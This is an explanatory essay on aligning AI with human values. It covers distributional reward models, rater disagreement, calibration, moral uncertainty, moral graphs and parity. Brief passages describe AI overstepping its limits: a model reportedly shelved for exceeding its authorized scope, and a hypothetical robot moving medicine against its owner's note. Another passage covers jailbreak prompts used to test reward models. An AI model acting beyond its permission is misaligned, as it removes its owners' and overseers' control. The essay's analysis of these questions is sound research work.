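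The choice of examples can also affect the outcome in unintended ways. When Rhodes replaced eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones, the models agreed on a partly different set of conditions, and 76% of the new unanimous answers were right instead of 58%. Following precedents can also shift the standard gradually, as in the paradox of the heap. If the owner accepted ten crumbs on Tuesday, eleven on Wednesday is hardly different. A robot that follows the nearest precedent each time could end up accepting a filthy counter unless it also keeps a record of the kitchens she has rejected.

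### Does a model that understands values act on them?

A robot could interpret the owner's note perfectly and still not follow it. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett started a long argument about how much such understanding helps with alignment. He pointed out that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones in everyday cases about as well as most people. If a central difficulty in alignment was specifying a function that scores outcomes as people would, he argued, then developers now had a fair approximation of one. He thought researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had been very pessimistic about alignment, should therefore become somewhat more hopeful.

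Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, which he co-founded, replied that they had always expected a highly capable AI to understand human values but pursue something else. Learning to predict what people want doesn't make an AI want it too. A robot might write an excellent essay on why nobody should move its owner's medicine, then move it because its training rewarded clear counters.

Barnett replied that he had meant something more specific. He argued that developers can consult a language model's judgments, check them and use them in training, which they couldn't do with knowledge locked inside a hostile superintelligence. This is a fair point, and Constitutional AI does use a model's reading of a principle as the training signal. But it leaves open whether the judging model stays accurate when another system is trained to score well with it, and whether the trained system acquires the value or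 only learns to behave well where its behavior can be judged.

Current evidence is mixed. In AM-Bench, agents almost always respected restrictions stated in their instructions, so today's models usually follow plain instructions. But Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to shelve the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

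Such an advanced model probably knew what authorization means, so this seems to support MIRI. But "scope" has an open texture too. An agent with permission to fix a program may have to decide whether that covers changing a shared settings file. Some overreach could come from reading the permission broadly, as GPT-4 did in the lift. Clearer instructions might help a model that misreads its permission, but they would do little for one that understands the limit and crosses it anyway.

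Developers can partly tell these apart by showing the model a record of the same action in a separate conversation and asking whether the action was within scope. If the model defends the action, the problem may be its interpretation. If it consistently identifies the action as a violation, it had the relevant understanding and something else caused the action.

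## Can a model record disagreement instead of averaging it away?

A standard reward model gives each outcome one score, so it can't show whether people disagree about keeping the pans in the drawer or don't mind. A *distributional reward model* gives each outcome a spread of scores instead. Ideally, the spread is wide for the photo of the drawer, where opinions differ, and narrow for a photo that everyone feels the same way about.

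### Two ways to describe a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions in 2023, and both learn from ordinary comparisons. The mean-and-variance version gives each photo an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely opinions vary around that average. It assumes that opinions follow a bell curve. To predict a comparison, it works out how often a randomly drawn opinion of photo A would be higher than a randomly drawn opinion of photo B:

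P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

The function Φ turns its input into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Training uses the same penalty as ordinary preference learning, but with this formula in place of Bradley–Terry.

Suppose photo A leads photo B by 1 point on average. If their standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the bottom of the fraction is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so A should win 84% of comparisons. If the standard deviations are 3 and 4, the bottom is 5, and A should win only 58%. A wide spread therefore affects comparisons, because a photo that divides people will sometimes beat very good photos and sometimes lose to bad ones, which rarely happens to a photo that everyone considers average.

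The categorical version gives each photo a probability for every score on a fixed, evenly spaced list, such as 1 to 5, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. To find the chance that A beats B, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which A scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Suppose half of people give the drawer a 5 and half a 1, while half give the oven a 2 and half a 1. The drawer scores higher 50% of the time and ties 25% of the time, so its chance of winning is 62.5%. This version can represent a household split between 1 and 5, which a bell curve would describe as having many lukewarm opinions around 3.

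### Why more data doesn't remove the spread

If people are split 55–45 over whether a counter with ten crumbs is tidy, collecting more votes measures the split more precisely but doesn't remove it. A distributional reward model is designed to learn that split, so even with unlimited data, the spread of its predicted rewards should settle at a fixed width instead of disappearing.

A model can be very uncertain for lack of data even where people mostly agree. The robot may have seen only three photos with medicine, although nearly every owner would want the medicine left alone. It may have seen thousands of photos with crumbs and have a precise estimate that owners are evenly split about them. Neither version has a separate output for how much relevant data the model has seen, so a narrow spread for an unfamiliar photo isn't good evidence that people agree about it.

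### The first test on chatbot data

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained models on each half separately and on the whole, without telling the models which instruction the raters had followed. They then calculated the *explained variance*:

r² = variance of the average scores ÷ (variance of the average scores + average variance within each answer's spread)

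If there were no disagreement about any answer, r² would be 1. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The mixture also scored lowest in the categorical version, at 0.41, compared with 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness. So the method detected that something was missing from the data, but it took people who knew the dataset's history to identify it. The figures are only comparable within the same version, since 0.53 describes the mixture in one and the harmlessness data alone in the other.

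The team also collected *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they checked whether the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one. For harmless prompts, they measured how often it picked the answer that raters had found more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
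| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low score" is the 0.01 quantile, the score that only 1% of an answer's spread falls below. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The article got a higher average score than a refusal, but its spread was so much wider that its low score was below the refusal's.

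Recording the spread didn't help by itself. When the team ranked answers by average score, harmful answers came out ahead more often with both distributional versions than with the standard model. The improvement came from ranking by the low score, a rule the designers chose. The experiment tested only reward models built with 2023 technology, not chatbots trained with them.

### The width that comparisons can't fix

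*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a mathematical problem with the mean-and-variance version. Developers can't determine how wide the spreads are from comparisons alone, however many they collect. Statisticians call such a quantity *unidentifiable*. In the photo example, suppose A leads by 1 point and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8. If we multiply everything by 5, the lead becomes 5 and the standard deviations become 3 and 4. The formula then gives 5 ÷ 5 = 1, so A still wins 84% of the time. Adding the same number to every average doesn't change the result either.

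Stretching all the scores together doesn't change which photo comes first, but it matters when the robot has to judge whether a spread is wide. A robot told to ask its owner whenever the standard deviation is above 2 would ask about neither photo with the first set of numbers and both with the second. And if raters only compare kitchens with kitchens and gardens with gardens, the kitchen scores and garden scores can stretch independently, so we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether people disagree more about kitchens or gardens.

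Fang and colleagues fix the scale with *anchor labels*, which say whether a single answer is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. For instance, raters could say whether a kitchen is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let these thresholds be at 0 and 1 on the score scale:

- If 84% of people call a photo acceptable and 50% call it good, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is also 1.
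- If 60% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, its average is still 1, but its standard deviation is about 4.

In general, let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ gives the two percentages. The standard deviation is the distance between the thresholds divided by z₁ − z₂, and the average is the low threshold plus z₁ standard deviations. Fang and colleagues prove that the two percentages are enough to find both unknowns for every answer the data cover.

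They then trained reward models on four datasets that record split votes. Without anchors, the mean-and-variance model did about as well as a standard one, but its averages and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Adding anchors weakened that correlation. Among models trained on MultiPref, the standard model reached 71.7% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, the mean-and-variance model without anchors reached 73.2%, and the anchored models reached between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on a second benchmark, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, against 59.3% for the standard one.

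The anchor labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, because the datasets contained no such labels from people. These labels gave the anchored models information that the others lacked, which may explain part of their higher accuracy. Using model-made labels also weakens the case for reading the spread as disagreement between people, because the proof assumes that anchor labels reflect the same range of opinion as the comparisons. A single judge's score, cut at two thresholds, shows that judge's rating of an answer, but not how many people would call the answer acceptable. To measure disagreement between people, developers would need to collect anchor labels from several people.

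### Opinions in clusters

Opinions often cluster around several points, which a bell curve can't represent because it has only one peak. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, looked at answers in HelpSteer2 that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings formed separate clusters for 28% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, for 46% of pairs, some raters thought one answer was better overall and others preferred the other. Raters agreed much more about harm, giving identical judgments in 87% of cases.

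Wang and colleagues' model uses *diffusion*, the technique behind many image generators. A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from a random score and removes the noise in steps, guided by those numbers, until it reaches a plausible rating. Each run starts from a different random score, so 32 runs give 32 ratings, which can form any number of clusters. For the photo of the drawer, about half the runs might end near 1 and the rest near 5.

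The team compared the model's distribution of ratings with the raters' by measuring how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model was also closer than the baseline (0.85 against 1.02), but it did slightly worse on two other measures.

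Multiple peaks appeared more often where people disagreed, but not reliably. The model produced them for 63% of the answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of the answers whose ratings were at most one point apart. Some of the peaks in the second group may be real, since a small group of raters can easily leave out a minority opinion. But a robot that treated multiple peaks as a sure sign of disagreement would report many disputes that don't exist.

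The spread also seems to reflect the model's difficulty in judging answers, as well as disagreement between people. Wang and colleagues had the model skip the 30% of cases where its own samples left the choice least certain. On a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy on the rest was 57.0%, up from 50.8% on the full set. These problems have correct answers, so people's values can't explain much of the spread there, and at least some of it must come from the model's difficulty. That difficulty is useful to know about, but it has a different remedy.

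### What a majority vote leaves out

A model can't learn from disagreement that was removed from the data before training. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examined a dataset in which three people had labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on nearly half the posts. In 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three people saw some harm and disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

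The paper compared three ways to train the same kind of language model. One used the majority's label, and another used the share of raters who chose each label. The third used a separate output for each of 106 raters, then averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

| Training method | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Confidence when wrong on hateful or offensive |
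|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Shares of raters | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate outputs | 83% | 55% | 50% |

The paper concludes that all three methods fail on disputed posts and that the solution must come from how people label the data. The accuracy figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because they count the majority's label as the right answer. When raters split two to one, even a randomly chosen rater matches the majority only two-thirds of the time, and a model that correctly reports the split gets no credit for it. The drop in confidence is a more relevant measure of whether a model records disagreement, and it suggests that keeping raters separate did preserve some of the disagreement.

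### Calibration when no single label is correct

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the photos it calls tidy with 70% confidence, 70% should be tidy. But when people disagree about what is tidy, the usual check compares the model with the majority verdict. If 70% of people call each photo tidy, the majority verdict is "tidy" for every photo, so the model scores best by being 100% confident.

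In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with artificial data in which one group of items had a 70–30 split. They applied *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 90% confidence between two options into 75%, while dividing by a number below 1 makes the model more confident. When they chose the number to fit majority labels, the calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% measured against those labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% measured against the full range of opinion.

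The team also used two datasets with many human judgments per item. In one, about 51 people identified the object in each small photograph. In the other, 100 people judged how the two sentences in each pair relate. The table gives the calibration error against people's actual opinions for one of the models tested on each dataset.

| Labels used to recalibrate | Photographs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
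| None | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Majority vote | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Everyone's labels | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| One random person's label for each item | 1.5% | 2.8% |

One person's label for each item worked about as well as everyone's, because the correction only needs to be right on average. For example, if a randomly chosen person judges each of 1,000 photos of counters with ten crumbs, about 550 labels will be "tidy" and 450 "untidy", so the data still contain the split. If developers instead pay for many votes on each photo and keep only the most common answer, all 1,000 labels may be "tidy", leaving less information about disagreement despite the extra expense.

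In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a correction can replace training a new model on the full range of opinion. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that five people had rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1%. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the predicted and actual shares of raters who chose each rating, so lower is better.

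| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| With temperature scaling on majority labels | 0.182 |
| With a 12-number correction fitted to the shares of raters | 0.144 |
| Retrained on the shares, with the same correction | 0.137 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.069 |

The best possible score isn't zero, because even a perfect account of public opinion wouldn't exactly match every sample of five raters. Correcting the old model closed 67% of the gap between its first score and the best possible one, and retraining brought this to 70%. The correction applies the same 12 numbers to every comment, so it can't supply information about a particular one. The original model's scores must already have indicated which comments were close calls, even though it was never trained on split votes.

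Simple recalibration therefore comes close to retraining when the old model's main fault is overconfidence. It doesn't always work this well, since temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap on a dataset about irony but only 27% on one about abuse. The more detailed correction added nothing on either. These results also fit those of Tao and colleagues. Recalibrating with majority labels can improve a badly overconfident model, as it did for the sentence pairs, but it corrects too little and can make a less overconfident model worse.

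Comparing the models on accuracy alone would have missed most of the difference between them. Training on the shares instead of the majority's labels raised accuracy, measured against the majority's labels, only from 0.685 to 0.696. Before any correction, it lowered the Brier score, for which lower is better, from 0.294 to 0.155.

Recording the split doesn't show who is on which side. The irony dataset includes the raters' gender, and a model that predicted the full split matched both men's and women's judgments better than one trained on the majority label. But the gap between the two groups stayed the same, because the model gives only one distribution for each comment. In the kitchen, such a model could predict that half the household wants the pans on the hob, but it wouldn't show that this is always the same half.

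### Careless raters, opposed values or a vague word

Suppose ten people rate the tidiness of a counter from 1 to 5. Five of them give it a 2 and five give it a 4. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. Any of the models above could learn this spread, but at least three stories fit it:

- The raters are careless, and each picks 2 or 4 more or less at random.
- Their values are opposed. Five like bare counters, and five like to have the spice jars within reach.
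- They all want the same sort of kitchen, but "tidy" is vague and they draw the line in different places.

Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random errors and differences in values as hidden context, so their method isn't meant to separate these causes of disagreement. The robot's designers should care which cause they are dealing with. Better raters would fix random errors, and a clearer question might fix disagreement over what was being asked, but neither would settle a difference in values.

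Asking the same people again helps to separate indifference from disagreement, and it is also the most direct way to detect carelessness. Statisticians would split the variance, which is 1 here, into variation within each person's answers and variation between people. All of it is within people for the careless raters and between people for the opposed ones.

Vagueness is harder to detect this way. People may waver when a counter is close to their own line, and might repeat their scores only 80% of the time. But a group would also average 80% if six people with firm, opposed views always repeated their scores and four careless people repeated theirs half the time (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%). With only the group's average, the designers couldn't tell whether people were wavering over a close case or the group was a mix of firm and careless scorers.

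Knowing which rater gave which score helps explain why raters disagree, if each person rates many photos. People who apply a vague word differently should still rank the photos in roughly the same order, from tidy to untidy, but differ in where they stop calling them tidy. Rhodes's language models showed this pattern when they sorted borderline rules. People with opposed values should rank some photos in opposite orders, with one group consistently preferring the photos with jars and the other preferring those without. Careless raters won't follow any consistent order.

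The reasons raters give can also help explain why they disagree. If one says the jars are in the way and another says they are handy, that suggests their values differ. If both mention the crumbs, but one sees too many and the other hardly any, they are probably using different thresholds.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* used a simple form of this test. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs where one rater chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", both had highlighted more than half of the words that either had highlighted. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. This overlap is evidence against the idea that one of them had simply misread the post. It doesn't rule out carelessness, and people can invent a reason after choosing a label.

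Designers can test for vagueness more directly by replacing a question like "Is this counter tidy?" with "Could you start cooking here without wiping anything?" If the split mostly disappears, the word "tidy" was probably causing it. If raters still disagree, they may have opposed values, or the new question may be vague too. In the study by Bisharat and colleagues, raters worked from written instructions with an example for each level of severity. The team attributes the raters' remaining disagreement to the task's subjectivity, but "moderate" still has borderline cases even with an example.

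Some cases belong to more than one category. Someone who cares a lot about hygiene may count even a few crumbs as untidy, so her use of the word "tidy" reflects her values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* similarly acknowledges that its data can't show whether raters' different thresholds come from their cultural backgrounds or from personal interpretation.

Most datasets can't be used for these tests. The Instagram dataset, for example, doesn't identify its raters. But developers wouldn't need the extra information for every photo. A smaller group of identified raters could judge a shared set of photos twice and explain some of their answers. Developers could then use the results to estimate what usually causes disagreement about each kind of mess.

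## What should a system do when there is no single right answer?

Armstrong's thought experiment about a hundred simulated copies of one person originally concerned population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how well their lives should go. The person has never thought about population ethics. Engineers introduce the subject to each copy in a slightly different way and ask for its opinion. Forty-five copies endorse *total utilitarianism*, the view that the best future is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Fifteen endorse *average utilitarianism*, the view that the best future is the one with the most well-being per person. The other 40 choose a compromise.

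Suppose a machine acting for this person has to choose between two policies. Policy X leads to a much larger population of slightly less happy people, and policy Y changes little. The three views score them like this (the scores are invented):

| | Total (45 copies) | Average (15) | Compromise (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The machine still needs a rule for combining the views, and the choice of rule changes the result:

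| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the most common view | 1 | 0.60 | X |
| Weight each view by how often it came up | 0.65 | 0.60 | X |
| Give all three views equal weight | 0.50 | 0.60 | Y |
| Compare the worst scores | 0 | 0.60 | Y |

In the second row, for example, X gets 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.65.

As with the ten crumbs, the opinions don't determine which rule to use. The engineers could ask the copies to pick a rule, but their answers would probably also vary with how the choice was presented.

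Each rule has a weakness. Adopting the most common view ignores 55 of the 100 opinions. Weighting by frequency makes the result depend on which introductions the engineers wrote. Weighting the views equally makes it depend on how the engineers count them, since splitting the compromise into two similar versions would double its influence. Comparing worst scores could let one eccentric copy outweigh the other 99. Armstrong suggests a softer version, a smooth minimum, which gives low scores extra influence without ignoring the others. He offers it and equal weights as cautious options, in case neglecting part of what people value turns out badly.

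The scores also have to share a scale. If average utilitarianism's scores ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, Y would get 1.2 under that view and win the frequency-weighted comparison by 0.69 to 0.65, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

### Weighing moral theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have developed the frequency-weighted rule in detail. Each moral theory gives every action a score and has a *credence*, a weight that may represent one person's confidence in the theory or the share of people who accept it. For each action, the standard rule multiplies each theory's score by that theory's credence and adds up the results.

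Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that these weights should change with the situation. They imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot that can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. One room contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains insulin that many diabetics may need because the country is under a military blockade. If FROBO followed a simple moral rule to go wherever someone is in immediate danger, it would go to the patient. Utilitarianism favours the insulin if the blockade lasts, but FROBO has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will. They therefore reduce utilitarianism's credence for the insulin room and leave it unchanged for the patient's room, where the outcome is easier to predict.

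Context can also weaken a rule. Whoever banned vehicles from the park in Hart's example probably didn't foresee an ambulance coming for an injured visitor, so the rule should carry less weight in that case.

Adjusting the weights separately for each action has a strange consequence. Change the case so that both theories favour the insulin. Utilitarianism scores it 10 and the patient 8, while the rule-based theory scores them 2 and 1. Both theories start with a credence of 0.5. If we multiply utilitarianism's credence for the insulin by 0.1 and rescale, the weights for that room become about 0.09 and 0.91:

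- insulin: 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 2 = 2.7
- patient: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

FROBO saves the patient, although both theories rank the insulin higher. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which holds that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking should too. Szabo and Modgil regard such violations as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They think the violations reveal a limitation of methods that ignore context, not necessarily a fault in their own.

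A utilitarian could reply that FROBO is unsure about the blockade, not about utilitarianism. If there is a 10% chance that the insulin will save 30 people, its expected benefit is 3 lives. FROBO can use that figure in the utilitarian score without changing the credences, which removes the paradox. This seems the better approach when FROBO can estimate how unreliable its forecast is, but it may not have the computing power to do so.

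### Counting votes

When the conflicting views belong to different people, a vote seems the natural way to choose between them. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's choices into one. If the hundred copies voted on the two policies, Y would win by 55 to 45, even though X wins under both the most common theory and the frequency-weighted average. This is because the supporters of the compromise prefer Y only slightly, but their votes count as much as anyone else's.

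With three options, majority voting may produce no winner at all. Suppose a lodger joins the household, and the three residents rank the places for the pans:

- owner: drawer, hob, oven
- partner: hob, oven, drawer
- lodger: oven, drawer, hob

The drawer beats the hob by two votes to one, the hob beats the oven, and the oven beats the drawer. Wherever the robot puts the pans, two of the three residents would prefer the same other place.

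A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to offer an answer. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the machine's, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the machine prefers any option that everyone prefers. Then the machine's score for each outcome must be a fixed weighted sum of people's scores. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who doesn't know which of the people she will turn out to be.

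The theorem depends on standard axioms that, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out, require a person to rank every pair of options or consider them equal. Someone deciding between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom may do neither. A weighted sum always ranks the options or scores them as equal, so a machine that uses one has to rely on a number she never gave.

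### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, raise different objections to voting. People often disagree because they live in different circumstances, and a vote or an average doesn't record which value suits which circumstances. People also change their values as they learn, and an average holds back those who have learned most.

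Klingefjord and colleagues propose a *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in particular situations. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, if paying attention to them is part of living well and not only a means to something else. For example, when you pick a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, whether it allows an intimate conversation counts as a value, but whether it is open does not.

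They tried the method on 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions for a chatbot: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider when answering. If they replied with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so.

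The interview ended with a *values card* listing what the person pays attention to, and 97% of participants produced one. The kitchen robot's owner might have a card for not wasting food that lists "leftovers somebody is looking forward to" and "food that would keep if I froze it today". This card gives the robot more guidance about the leftover curry than "don't waste food" does.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it against other concerns. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one. Participants agreed, for instance, that it is wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints.

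To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links pointing to them. In a simplified version, every value starts with 1 point and passes its total along its arrow. If the arrows run from B to A and from A to D, A ends up with 2 points and D with 3. Counting only the incoming arrows would give A and D one vote each, but here D's score also reflects the judgment that A is wiser than B.

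The process took participants a median of 15 minutes. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's position in the graph was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two trials with similar groups on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. One trial repeated an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write a constitution for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion question. Participants rated the moral graph higher on every question about legitimacy. This is encouraging, but people may enjoy 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer however their answers are used. Participants were also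 judging only the graph, because nobody had yet tested a model trained on it.

The evidence that the graph finds wisdom is weaker. In the abortion case, as more people took part, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues hoped for this result, but it covers only one value and one question. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so people may have agreed because the stories were well told, a risk the researchers acknowledge. One way to measure this effect would be to show other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change.

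Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework, which would undermine the claim that the cards give detailed guidance. Part of the result may also be due to the software, which showed people cards similar to their own.

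About 4% of the time, the researchers left a conflict out of the graph because they found no value that balanced the two sides. In those cases, the model would have to use its own discretion. They also accept that the method has no solution for cycles. They suggest separate models for different people, or voting.

### A grammar for values

*Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper co-led by the moral graph's three creators, generalizes the idea to *thick models of value*. These models restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. A designer might accept only considerations that are part of living well, only norms that a community practises, or only changes that correct an error in an earlier value. If honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the listener may explain when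 each should come first.

The added structure is meant to stop a system from confusing a value with a habit or a slogan. When a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant could find out that she means enjoying physical activity, instead of trying to improve every number on her blood test. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

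A deeper objection is that the grammar may change what people mean. In the moral graph trial, some participants began with answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflection, they attended to things like opportunities for the girl to consult trusted mentors. A devout participant could complain that the translation leaves out the authority of scripture, which was their whole point. Klingefjord and colleagues have some evidence against this objection, because people whose first messages sounded ideological felt just as well represented as everyone else. But they said so at the end of the session, when the interviewer's way of describing their values was fresh in their minds.

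### When neither option is better

Most of the rules so far are designed to produce a winner, or at least a tie. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a draft workshop paper, Chang (2025) argues that some choices have neither. Suppose a donor is deciding between Oxfam and the Against Malaria Foundation and judges that neither is better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one would break the tie, so 100 extra mosquito nets should settle the matter, but often they don't. Yet the donor can still compare the two charities and choose for good reasons. Chang concludes that they are *on a par*, a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal.

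The donor may not know which charity is better, so Chang also considers someone who tastes two teas and knows exactly how each one tastes to her at that moment. The taster can still find neither tastier, and a slight improvement to one of them may not change her mind.

Chang distinguishes parity from vagueness by how people may resolve each. If a vehicle is a borderline case of a bus, they can settle the question arbitrarily, but nobody should flip a coin to decide where a foster child will live. By this test, the robot may flip a coin to settle a borderline case like the ten crumbs, but not to decide whether the kitchen table should be used for a child's half-finished model or a family dinner.

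I expect defenders of vagueness to resist this argument, because the two examples also differ in their stakes. A hospital shouldn't flip a coin to settle a borderline case of "able to consent" either, even though the phrase is vague. If they are right, a robot should decide whether to ask people based on how much is at stake, and it doesn't need to work out first whether the case is one of parity or vagueness.

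Chang's proposal for AI follows from the fourth relation. Existing systems can choose A, choose B or treat them as tied. Chang would add a fourth output, "hard choice", which hands the decision to people. One version gives each criterion a range of weights instead of a single weight. Suppose a hiring system scores Arun 8 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, and Bing 5 and 8. The company thinks productivity should carry between 40% and 70% of the weight:

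| Weight on productivity | Arun | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The ranking depends on the weight, so the system flags a hard choice. The choice is still hard if Arun's productivity rises to 8.2, just as the extra nets didn't settle the donor's choice.

If the hiring committee commits to productivity, the system raises the lower limit from 40% to just over 57%, the smallest change that puts Arun ahead. This affects later candidates. Choosing between Charlie, with scores of 7 and 5, and Delicia, with 6 and 6, would have been hard before, but now Charlie comes out ahead. The committee can also pick Arun without committing to anything, in which case the system records the choice and leaves the weights unchanged.

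In Chang's view, the committee has to actually make the commitment, because people create part of an option's value by committing to it. A system can't replace the committee even if it predicts perfectly what the committee would commit to. This gives people a lasting role that they don't have in an assistance game.

The practical weakness is that somebody has to choose the 40% and the 70%, and the line between easy and hard choices may be as vague as the values themselves. Chang accepts that the same mathematics allows other philosophical interpretations, so a working system wouldn't prove that parity exists. The system might also interrupt people so often that it is useless in some fields, though Chang thinks AI may be a poor fit for those fields anyway.

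### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that machines should leave hard choices to people, but it bases this on the machine's role. It argues that a system should meet standards suited to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Developers already use something like these standards when they ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful. The raters are judging what makes a good answer from an assistant, which may not be the answer they would want for themselves.

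For a narrow job such as buying groceries, people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, so a single score may be adequate. A general assistant needs a broader standard. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it lets the person's values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it may refuse to help harm them. If someone asks whether to emigrate to a secure country without political freedom, it helps them understand both futures and stays neutral about which is better.

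People can disagree about this standard too. Some would expect a good assistant to stay neutral when the Christian girl asks about abortion, while others would think neutrality fails her. Still, people may agree more easily on the assistant's role than on abortion. People with opposite views on a question often accept the same rules for how a doctor or a teacher should discuss it.

Leaving a choice to people also isn't neutral if what the system does in the meantime favours one of them. Suppose the robot leaves the pans where it finds them until the owner and her partner agree. If he usually cooks last, the pans will be on the hob every morning, as he prefers, and he has no reason to negotiate. The robot could instead alternate weekly between the drawer and the hob until they agree. That gives each of them what they want half the time and is easy to reverse, but the couple should be able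 to reject it too.

Some choices can't be divided or postponed. FROBO can't consult a committee while both rooms are burning, and if it does nothing, both the patient and the insulin will be lost. The hospital would have to decide in advance which rule FROBO should follow, and tell patients and staff who made that decision so that they can challenge it.

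## What happens when a learned value is pursued hard?

Suppose the household robot has learned to score plans for tidiness. It scores some a little too high and others a little too low, but the errors cancel out over all the plans it might consider. However, the robot carries out the plan with the highest score, and a plan is more likely to come first if the robot has overrated it.

This is one form of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law matters for every method that gives a system a learned score to maximize.

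### The best of a hundred plans

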